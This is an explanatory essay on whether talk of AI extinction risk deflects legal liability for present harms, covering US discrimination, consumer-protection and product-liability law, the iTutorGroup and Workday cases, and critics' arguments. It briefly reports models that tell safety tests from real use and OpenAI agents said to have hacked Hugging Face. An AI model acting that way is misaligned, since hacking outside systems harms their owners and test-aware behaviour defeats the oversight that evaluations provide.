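# The argument that existential-risk framing deflects legal liability for present AI harms

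## What the argument claims and the law it refers to

Existential-risk framing presents the main danger of artificial intelligence as human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, usually caused by models more capable than today's. Since 2023, critics of the AI industry have argued that this framing also helps the industry legally by drawing attention away from duties that firms already owe to people their products injure now. Most of the dispute has taken place in the United States and concerns American law.

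A small case that began before the dispute illustrates the idea. iTutorGroup, an e-learning company, hired tutors to teach English to students in China. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, sued the company for allegedly programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The trade publication HR Dive reported that one applicant gave her real birth date and was rejected immediately. About a day later she resubmitted the application with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC counted more than 200 people the software had rejected because of their age. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled in 2023 for $365,000. A court order also forbade it to ask for a birth date before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights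 Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

A lawyer in such a case asks who suffered harm, who is responsible and what they owe. These questions take work to answer even when the facts are this plain. The parties planned to spend the first phase of evidence-gathering on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, whom the age-discrimination statute does not protect. The software's sophistication hardly matters, because the alleged rule only compares two dates, which a clerk could have done by hand.

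Someone who runs safety evaluations on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would instead ask whether the same software, or a successor, could help cause a catastrophe. A filter for job applications cannot escape its operators' control or teach a novice to make a pathogen, so it would rightly pass, but the company might still owe 200 people money.

Proponents of the deflection argument hold that talk of extinction draws the attention of legislators, regulators and the public away from firms' present legal duties and towards voluntary safety tests. They argue that firms therefore face less liability than they otherwise would, meaning fewer enforceable duties to pay for harm, repair it or accept a penalty for it.

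This argument is narrower than the distraction argument, the general complaint that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms, whether or not any law is involved. It also contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that firms try to reduce their liability, and the second is that existential-risk framing helps them do it. A firm can lobby against lawsuits by talking about innovation or competition with China and never mention extinction, so evidence of lobbying alone does not prove the second claim.

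### Four bodies of law

In this dispute, "existing law" means statutes and court-made rules that apply to any business, whether or not it uses AI. Critics mostly mean consumer protection, discrimination law, product liability and negligence.

The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal consumer-protection statute, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025), which enforces the act, sets out the tests in a guide to its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The agency need not prove that the firm meant to mislead. A vendor that advertises a hiring tool as free of bias without evidence could break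 this law even if the tool has not yet rejected any applicants.

Federal remedies for a first offence are limited. The FTC can hold a hearing before an administrative judge and then order a firm to stop, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. Fines apply mainly when a firm violates such an order or breaks a specific trade rule. To win money for consumers after an administrative order, the agency must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency used to obtain refunds more quickly through its injunction power, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Private consumers cannot sue under the federal Act, but they can usually sue under their state's consumer-protection statute, which the state attorney general also enforces.

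A plaintiff can win a discrimination case in two ways. The first is to prove intent, meaning that the employer treated people worse because of their age, race, sex or another protected trait. A birth-date cutoff of the kind the EEOC alleged against iTutorGroup is a very clear example. The second is to prove disparate impact, meaning unequal results for a protected group, which does not require proof of intent. In age cases, as the EEOC's *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age* (2012) explains, the worker must identify the specific practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age. In race or sex cases, the employer must meet a harder standard and show business necessity.

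Disparate impact matters for AI because a model can learn a pattern that nobody intended. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) cite Amazon's hiring algorithm, which downgraded women because the historical data recorded more hiring of men.

The largest test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit in a California federal court against a company whose software screens applicants for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use, or even identify, characteristics such as race or age. If so, that is a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not defeat a claim about unequal results. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees,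 may bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, so for now whether applicants can bring these claims depends on where they sue.

It is harder to decide who is responsible in Workday's case than in iTutorGroup's, because Workday is not the employer. The law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", since its customers had plausibly handed over to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Workday still disputes this, and in November 2026 it told the court it was a vendor that made none of the decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday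 argues that for the great majority of them there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or screened them. Judge Lin will hear that argument in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

The EEOC can sue over job discrimination, and so can the individual after filing a charge with the agency. In an age case, the individual has to wait only 60 days after filing, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. A plaintiff who wins can get the job and the lost pay. If the age discrimination was especially malicious or reckless, a court may add a sum equal to the back pay, but the EEOC notes that victims cannot recover damages for mental anguish in age cases.

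Federal enforcement of disparate impact has nearly stopped. In September 2025, following an executive order, the EEOC directed its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact, according to the National Law Review. The agency also will not start or continue lawsuits based only on that theory, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue on that theory. The change greatly reduces the liability that hiring-tool firms face from the federal government, and its stated grounds are equality of opportunity and merit, which are unrelated to extinction.

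Product liability is governed by state law and enforced mostly through private lawsuits. A person injured by a product, or the family if that person has died, sues the maker or seller for money. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. For a design defect, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk; some instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the seller left out reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable risk. Damages cover bodily injury, death and property damage, but generally not purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant would fail with this claim. The parents of a teenager who came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot might succeed, but they would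 first have to persuade the court that software is a "product", since judges developed these rules for physical goods.

Negligence is the most general of the four. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and so caused actual damage. The usual remedy is compensation, plus punitive damages if the conduct was reckless. Negligence cases formally concern the firm's conduct rather than its product, but they resemble product cases in suits over design and warnings, because both depend on what was reasonable. Other fields use the standard too. For example, the EEOC drew on the law of negligence and other civil wrongs to define "reasonable" in its age discrimination rule. For AI, the hard part is likely to be proof. The plaintiff has to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury,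 when most of the relevant facts are in the developer's files.

### What a frontier safety evaluation measures

In a frontier safety evaluation, testers give a model tasks that stand in for steps towards a disaster. They may ask it to troubleshoot laboratory work on a pathogen, to find and exploit a flaw in software, or to carry out a long project without supervision. They compare the results with thresholds the developer has set in advance. If the model crosses one, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or delay its release. The evaluation therefore estimates what a model could do rather than recording what it has done to anyone.

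The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which some 30 governments and international bodies helped oversee, describes such tests changing what firms do. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. The tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

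Bengio and his co-writers limited this edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, dropping bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explain the change as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. A critic could still see it as a small example of deflection, but a scientific review cannot change anyone's legal liability.

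The developer sees the full results first. Outside testers, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, see what their agreements with the developer allow. The public normally gets a summary that the developer writes and publishes when it releases the model. Developers often report some bias tests in the same document, but the thresholds for catastrophe do not depend on them. Someone the model has injured usually has no right to see more unless a lawsuit gets far enough for a judge to order the firm to hand over documents. The FTC can demand documents and written answers from a firm it is investigating, and can ask a court to enforce the demand.

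### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

Licensing and compulsory testing apply before any harm occurs. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Lawsuits and penalties mostly come after harm, and the four bodies of law described above rely mainly on them. But these laws can also act earlier. The FTC may ask a court to stop a firm that is about to break the law, and iTutorGroup's settlement binds it for at least five years. The prospect of paying damages also changes how firms behave before anyone is hurt, and this deterrence is a large part of the purpose of damages.

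People who worry about catastrophe have a serious reason to want rules that apply before harm occurs, because a lawsuit requires a surviving victim or family, a cause that someone can prove and a defendant with enough money to pay. A large enough disaster would bankrupt any company, and the threat of a suit gives a company no reason to take more care beyond that point. But testing before release finds only the problems testers thought to look for, and testers looking for bioweapons risks won't find an age cutoff.

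Tokson and colleagues, who are law professors, suggest combining government screening of models, which could catch dangerous systems before release, with liability for later harm, which would push developers to test more carefully. The deflection argument concerns the voluntary evaluation regime, meaning the tests, reports and commitments that a firm adopts by choice and that carry no legal penalty of their own. A government licensing test that a firm could fail falls outside the argument because it would itself be a legal duty.

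### Spring 2023

The dispute took its present shape within about ten weeks. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society, objected that the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She could point to a concrete kind of enforcement, because the FTC had warned AI companies the month before about making false claims for their products. But the letter fits the deflection argument poorly, because its signatories also wanted governments to establish liability for harm that AI causes.

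On 25 April four federal agencies, including the FTC and the EEOC, jointly declared that existing law applied to automated systems. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent academic researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The company heads' signatures did much to increase critics' suspicion, because their companies were potential defendants.

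Three days after the Senate hearing, a magistrate judge in New York approved a confidentiality order for the evidence in the iTutorGroup case, and on 9 August the parties told the court that they had settled.

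## The critics' reasoning, and the philosophical objections to it

In March 2023, Sarah Myers West of AI Now objected that the pause letter distracted from enforcement. After the Senate hearing in May, where many speakers favoured licensing AI companies, she told The Verge that licensing could end as a "superficial checkbox exercise", with companies that "don't face any real liability when these systems go wrong". She also said that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future", generally by talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system smarter than humans across a range of tasks.

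Her remarks, taken together, contain the whole deflection argument:

1. Prominent people, including the heads of AI companies, locate the main danger of AI in future models.
2. Legislators, regulators and journalists follow them, and spend less time on harm from products already on sale.
3. Voluntary safety tests, or licences that are easy to get, become the accepted remedy.
4. AI companies therefore face less liability for present harms than they otherwise would.

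Most critics state two or three of these steps and imply the rest. This makes the argument look simpler than it is, because any step can fail while the others hold.

### What has to be true at each step

The critics' argument depends on speakers placing the danger in the future. A warning about extinction does that only if it leaves out today's products. Altman came close at the hearing when he said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching AGI. The Verge noted that nobody at the hearing mentioned AI-driven surveillance, and that facial recognition, which has led to wrongful arrests, came up only once, in passing.

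The critics' claim about lawmakers is right only if time spent on rogue AI would otherwise have gone to present harms such as biased hiring software. It is wrong if a Senate committee takes that time from farm subsidies, or simply works more on AI than it used to. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes one way that time could be diverted from present harms. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, runs a fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The example shows that people worried about catastrophe had access to lawmakers, but not that discrimination or consumer protection received less time as a result.

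The scarcity of attention also varies by institution. An agency has a fixed number of investigators and a legislature has limited floor time, so one subject can crowd out another. But a court hears the cases that people file, so Derek Mobley could sue Workday without first getting legislators' attention.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, call the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 "toothless". That is fair, in that a company could break them without penalty. But a voluntary commitment, such as one to run tests, reduces liability only if somebody accepts it in place of a rule or an enforcement action that would otherwise have come.

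A licence would not by itself protect an AI company from liability, just as a driver with a valid licence still has to pay for the people he injures. For that to change, the licensing statute might bar lawsuits, juries might accept the licence as proof of reasonable care, or agencies might start to treat licensed companies as another regulator's responsibility. Myers West's prediction depends on one of these happening. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out after she wrote about the potential harms of language models, was more hopeful. She told The Verge that a licence for individual developers could bring responsible AI "into a legal structure", provided that companies could not easily bend the standards. As an example of such bending, she cited Clearview AI, which sold facial recognition to police forces as "100 percent" accurate based on tests that experts call skewed. Consumer-protection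 law would already cover such a claim if a company made it to ordinary customers, so a published test can create liability as well as replace it.

Critics explain the last step of the argument least. Existing law still applies when legislators focus on other things. The iTutorGroup case, for example, proceeded to settlement during the months when extinction was in the headlines. Misplaced attention lowers liability only if it affects what agencies or legislators do: agencies bring fewer cases, legislators fail to close a gap such as the doubt over whether software is a "product", or a new statute protects firms from suit. Liability can also fall for unrelated reasons, as it did when the EEOC gave up disparate-impact cases.

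### Lost attention, a weaker remedy, or a different legal status

Critics who make the argument have different losses in mind. The plainest claim about lost attention comes from the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of its report *Artificial Power*. AI Now argues that in policy fights, worries about existential risk have often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI and moved attention away from "enforcing existing laws on the books". The chapter cites a speech that Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave on the sidelines of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Harris called the existential threats profound, then described faulty and discriminatory systems that were already hurting people as threats that "to many people, also feel existential". AI Now reads the speech as an exception to the mood of the summit, but it also shows that a senior politician could use an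 event about catastrophe to draw attention to present harms.

Loi and colleagues offer a philosophical reason to expect that present harms will lose attention. They say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. If a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, the policy saves a billion lives in expectation. By that measure, it outweighs any discrimination case. They argue that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other, but that one framework "is designed to override the other".

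This is a reasonable criticism of a strict longtermist, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone now alive within twenty years doesn't need to count a quadrillion future people to justify their concern, and many people with that fear are not longtermists at all. Loi and colleagues also describe a chain in which human-rights violations erode democracy, which leads to failures of coordination and then to an inability to deal with existential threats. A longtermist who found that chain plausible would have their own reasons to care about present harms. The override also applies to people who are choosing priorities, whereas a judge hearing an age-discrimination claim does not weigh it against the survival of humanity.

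Myers West has also objected to the proposed remedy. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she said she was disappointed by how much weight Senator Chuck Schumer's effort on AI legislation seemed to put on audits, because under-resourced outsiders would have to police companies worth many billions. She preferred measures such as local bans on facial recognition, which are new rules, so she was asking for more than the enforcement of existing ones. *AI's False Gods* makes a similar complaint about the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which set many testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI or by following their lead. It also describes a California bill, SB 813, that would let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in court. If that description is right, the bill would directly connect a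 weak remedy to lower liability, a link the argument depends on.

Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics at Leibniz Universität Hannover, goes further than the other critics. In January 2026 he told Business Insider that companies that present themselves as guardians against catastrophe are "treated like national-security actors rather than product vendors, which dilutes liability". He wants policymakers to apply existing product-liability and duty-of-care law to AI. His claim is about what kind of defendant people take an AI company to be, so it could be true even if everyone paid full attention to present harms.

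American law does give some military suppliers this sort of protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised a defence for contractors that build equipment to the government's precise specifications. A company that sells a chatbot to the public could not use this defence, because the government did not specify the chatbot. The article reports no example of a court treating an AI company as a security actor, so for now Osborne's point is better read as a claim that politicians and regulators defer to AI companies.

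A further problem with the argument is that companies seem able to avoid legal duties by talking about China, without mentioning existential risk. AI Now's chapter argues that since the mid-2010s they have used the idea of an AI race with China to resist regulation, including a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. This is good evidence that companies try to avoid legal duties, but much of it predates the time when extinction became a common subject in Washington. AI Now's answer is that talk of existential risk feeds the race, because it makes AI look like an all-powerful weapon that a rival must not have. That could be so, but existential-risk framing would then be at most one contributor to the China argument, which was already working.

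Events in 2025 make the causal claim even harder to defend. AI Now itself says that the second Trump administration dropped the earlier concern with safety, and that Republicans began to target groups that wanted laws about catastrophic risk. If that concern had been shielding companies from existing law, enforcement should have recovered. Instead, the administration removed Democratic commissioners from the FTC and cut staff who enforced existing law against dominant companies. AI Now could reply that the safety efforts had already done their damage by bringing government and industry closer together. That may be true, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

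In September 2026 the legal version of the argument came from an unexpected source, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump and no supporter of regulation. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, Sacks answered: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks and does not take his side, but agrees that liability is a key issue. Sacks's objection depends on the approval process superseding liability, which would happen only if the law creating the process said so or courts read it that way.

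### Plan or accident

Some critics think AI companies do this on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette makers met, worried that new science on smoking would bring government limits. They called for further research rather than attacking the science directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives have found a different method. They point to a much larger future harm, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built.

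His political example is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, a few seconds later, praised the "voluntary rules" that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The order of events fits the deflection argument well, but the closeness of two passages in a speech does not show that one led to the other, and a politician could have wanted a weaker law for commercial reasons.

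Kayser-Bril is also suspicious of the pause letter because executives who signed it, including Elon Musk, did not pause their own AI work. But the letter includes a request for liability rules, which counts against that suspicion.

A company that publicly predicts a catastrophe may weaken its legal defence if that catastrophe happens, but it can still dispute claims about present harms. In negligence and product liability cases, the plaintiff usually has to show that a risk was foreseeable, and a chief executive's public warning makes that easy. A warning about catastrophe doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, though, and the company can still defend itself against that person's claim by casting doubt on the evidence, as cigarette makers did. Kayser-Bril reports that in litigation in early 2026, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame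 their products for addiction.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, rejects the idea that this framing is a deliberate plan. He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

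This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that the companies did not invent it. But companies could still be using a sincere fear selectively. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still prefer the response that costs their employer least.

Several critics hold this second kind of view, which does not require a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks opportunism is more likely than a secret meeting. Loi and colleagues explain why the existential-risk story would appeal to companies anyway. A company's profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. The risk therefore costs the company nothing in the near term, whereas a duty to compensate injured users would cost it money.

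In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) grants that there are "plenty of true believers" but argues that their view became the industry standard partly because it was convenient. She calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass blame along until nobody holds it. In her main example, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI called the hack a "warning shot" for the world. Houser thinks talk of what the agents did by themselves drew attention away from the company's lax security and the people who had set the agents running.

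A company that told a court its software acted on its own would have a poor defence, because negligence concerns the care the company took. But most injuries never reach a court, and if reporters and victims think of an incident as something a machine did, fewer victims may look for someone to sue. Nobody has measured whether this happens. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists as an open dispute whether AI companies benefit at all from directing attention to existential risk.

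Bristow and colleagues also trace many of these quarrels to a single disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. An hour a legislator spends on that risk is wasted if the chance is negligible, no matter how much time remains for addressing discrimination, but it looks well spent if the chance is 10%. Some of the argument about distraction is therefore about the size of the risk, and studying how legislators spend their time won't settle that part.

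### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The most careful reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They are mostly philosophers, several at KU Leuven in Belgium. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer, as AI Now does on the other side. But they lay out their reasoning step by step, so a reader can check it.

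Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from the popular media. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

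| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose: funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry | Not established; money can go to both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and urge self-regulation | Partly; academics and others speak too | More likely their existing wealth and power did | It could, but companies in many industries behave this way |
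| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Limited evidence; they also respond to present harms that hurt their brands | Companies seem to use other methods | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws and orders suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", but concede that there could be *some* distraction. Their example of a real trade-off is technical. A person worried about bias may want developers to clean the training data, but some accounts of existential risk imply that this would achieve little.

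Swoboda and colleagues make the argument slightly too easy to defeat, because their version requires all four effects at once, while a critic needs only one that distracts. They partly make up for this by examining each effect separately. Their point about causes is the most valuable part of the paper, since critics often observe that two things happened in the same year without showing that one caused the other.

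### How the reply fares on liability

Swoboda and colleagues set out to answer the distraction argument, and much of their evidence has little bearing on the narrower legal argument. Investment figures, for example, don't show who can sue whom.

The critics cite Google's response in February 2024, when its Gemini image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, as evidence that companies attend to present harms. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Google did attend to a present harm, but it acted by choice, to protect its reputation, and owed nobody anything as a result. A supporter of the deflection argument would call this a typical voluntary remedy.

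Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that the company prefers silence about all harms to loud talk about future ones, but it could restrict what employees say and still talk loudly about future harms itself. If the allegation is true, it supports the claim that companies try to limit their legal exposure, though by a method that doesn't involve talk of extinction.

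The evidence about politicians is more relevant, because some of it concerns law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. If the deflection argument were right, we would expect fewer new statutes on present harms, so these bills count against it, at least for one kind of harm in one state. President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias and fraud among other things, is weaker evidence because it mainly gave instructions to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

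Newsom also vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues rightly use this to show that existential-risk framing does not control legislation. The veto did leave the companies with voluntary tests, as the critics had predicted, but not for the reason the critics gave. People worried about catastrophe had asked for a binding law, much of the industry had fought it, and Newsom's reasons for the veto included two familiar commercial objections, the burden on companies and the risk to innovation.

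Both Kayser-Bril and Swoboda et al. note that industries such as tobacco and energy have historically played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI companies have invented a new trick. Swoboda et al. infer that exaggerating the danger would be a foolish way to avoid regulation, because alarming the public would lead to more regulation. Their inference is sound for regulation in general, but a law can increase regulation while reducing liability. For example, a legislature could require safety tests before release and, in return, protect companies that pass them from later lawsuits. Public alarm would have helped bring about that exchange.

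They also accept that a law could distract if it placed burdens on companies only once AI reached certain future capabilities, but they say that political leaders have not taken this approach. Altman proposed a very similar law to the Senate in 2023. His proposal would not have repealed any existing duties, so on its own it would have left people harmed by current products with the claims they already had. How much those claims protected them depends on how far consumer-protection, discrimination and injury law already covered AI.

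## The regulators' claim that AI has no exemption from existing law

Three weeks before Altman testified, the heads of four federal agencies declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Chopra, Clarke and colleagues issued the declaration on 25 April 2023 in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, on behalf of the FTC, the EEOC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lending and other consumer finance. Lina Khan, who signed for the FTC, said in a CFPB (2023) press release the same day, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

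Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, had already made this point on 5 April, when he called the idea that AI is unregulated "a very powerful myth" at a conference of privacy professionals. MediaPost's *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated* reports that he understood why people believed the myth, since they wonder how "dusty old laws" could apply to mysterious new technologies.

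The deflection argument needs the premise that AI has no exemption from existing law, and the joint statement supplies it. The statement was not a reply to existential-risk framing, and it doesn't mention extinction or the pause letter published a month earlier.

### What the agencies cited

The signatories used "automated systems" to mean any software that automates work or helps people make decisions, so an age filter like the one in the iTutorGroup case would count. Each agency named the law it enforces and something it had already done.

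| Agency | Law it cited | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Consumer finance law, including bans on discrimination and on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | A circular telling lenders that a complex model is no excuse for breaking the law |
| Civil Rights Division | Constitutional provisions and statutes against discrimination in housing, lending, jobs, education and voting | A filing telling a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants |
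| EEOC | Job-discrimination law | Guidance on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software |
| FTC | The FTC Act's bans on unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition | Orders requiring firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected |

The FTC's orders are the only penalties in the last column. The agency had also warned that a firm may break the FTC Act by deploying AI before taking steps to assess and reduce the risks. If a court agreed, firms would already have a legal duty to do some testing before release, at least for ordinary consumer harms. A firm that tested only for catastrophe might not have met that duty.

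Chopra and colleagues then described three possible sources of unlawful discrimination. A dataset may leave out some groups or record past bias, and a model can pick up on inputs that correlate with race or another protected trait. Sometimes even the developer cannot tell how a system reaches its results, which makes it hard to know whether they are fair. Developers may also misjudge who will use a system, in what setting, or what practice it will replace. All of these problems can occur in a modest credit-scoring model. Opacity also hinders enforcement by hiding the evidence that a victim or an agency would need.

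The statement made no new rule, and according to its closing note, it creates no rights or obligations and cannot be enforced. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) told its clients that the statement broke no new ground, and read it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely in the near term. On that reading, the agencies relied on existing law partly because they did not expect new legislation soon.

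### A refused loan

Lending shows what it can mean for existing law to apply to AI. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on car loans, and the model turns down an applicant after weighing hundreds of inputs in combinations that the bank's own staff cannot follow. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the bank must give her a written statement of the specific reasons or tell her how to get one. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the bank must still do this if the model is too complex to supply the reasons.

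Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the bank say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank can tick the closest reason on a sample form only if the model actually used that factor. A different statute may require it to send her the main factors behind her credit score, but doing so does not satisfy the Act.

A bank could instead run a second program to estimate which inputs mattered most, but the CFPB says in a footnote that the bank must be able to check the estimate's accuracy, because such programs only approximate the model. That check may not be possible with the least interpretable models. If the bank has no other way to find the true reasons, it cannot legally use the model for this decision. "A creditor's lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence.

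Congress's 1976 requirement that lenders tell applicants why they were denied credit limits which AI models a bank may use today. An applicant does not have to prove that the bank discriminated or identify the model's error, because failing to give her the reasons is itself a violation. Courts have said that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate, and an applicant who learns the reason can correct a mistake in her file.

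The circular only explained this duty, which already existed. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, but according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the agency did not question the conclusions of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The Act and the regulation still bind lenders.

### Khan, AI Now and the choice to wait

Khan extended the claim from lenders and employers to the companies that build AI. In her New York Times op-ed of 3 May, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, Khan (2023) wrote that the new tools "are not exempt from existing rules". She compared the moment with the mid-2000s, when Facebook and Google offered free services and paid for them by tracking their users. She thought that a handful of companies might now use their control of cloud computing and data to shut out rivals, that businesses could collude on prices through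 shared software, and that scammers could produce convincing messages cheaply. In fraud cases, the FTC would look beyond the scammers to "the upstream firms that are enabling them".

Fortune (2023) began its report on the op-ed by contrasting Khan's concern about concentrated power with warnings that AI might overpower its creators. Khan did not draw that contrast herself. She was arguing against people who thought AI required new laws, and many of them had no particular view about extinction.

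AI Now Institute's *Confronting Tech Power* (April 2023) complained that the surge of excitement about AI was "drawing considerable energy toward far-off hypotheticals" and away from the work at hand. It argued that AI companies "already exist in a regulated space", so policymakers did not have to start from scratch. Several members of AI Now had joined the FTC in 2021 to advise Khan's office on AI, and were in their last month there when ChatGPT appeared. That work gave them firsthand knowledge of the agency's powers, but it also makes AI Now's agreement with Khan weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

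The claim matters to the deflection argument because a firm can only draw attention away from duties that exist. If current law did not cover AI, a rejected borrower would have to wait for Congress to act, as would the potential victims of a future catastrophe. If current law does cover AI, the borrower's case can go ahead now, and an official who delays it until the country has rules for systems approaching AGI is making a choice that critics can reasonably ask the official to explain.

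But this shows only that waiting is a choice, not that fear of extinction explains why anyone waited. In the spring of 2023, the agencies did not appear to be waiting. Khan's example of a missed opportunity is the growth of online tracking, which happened when hardly anyone in government was worried about extinction from AI.

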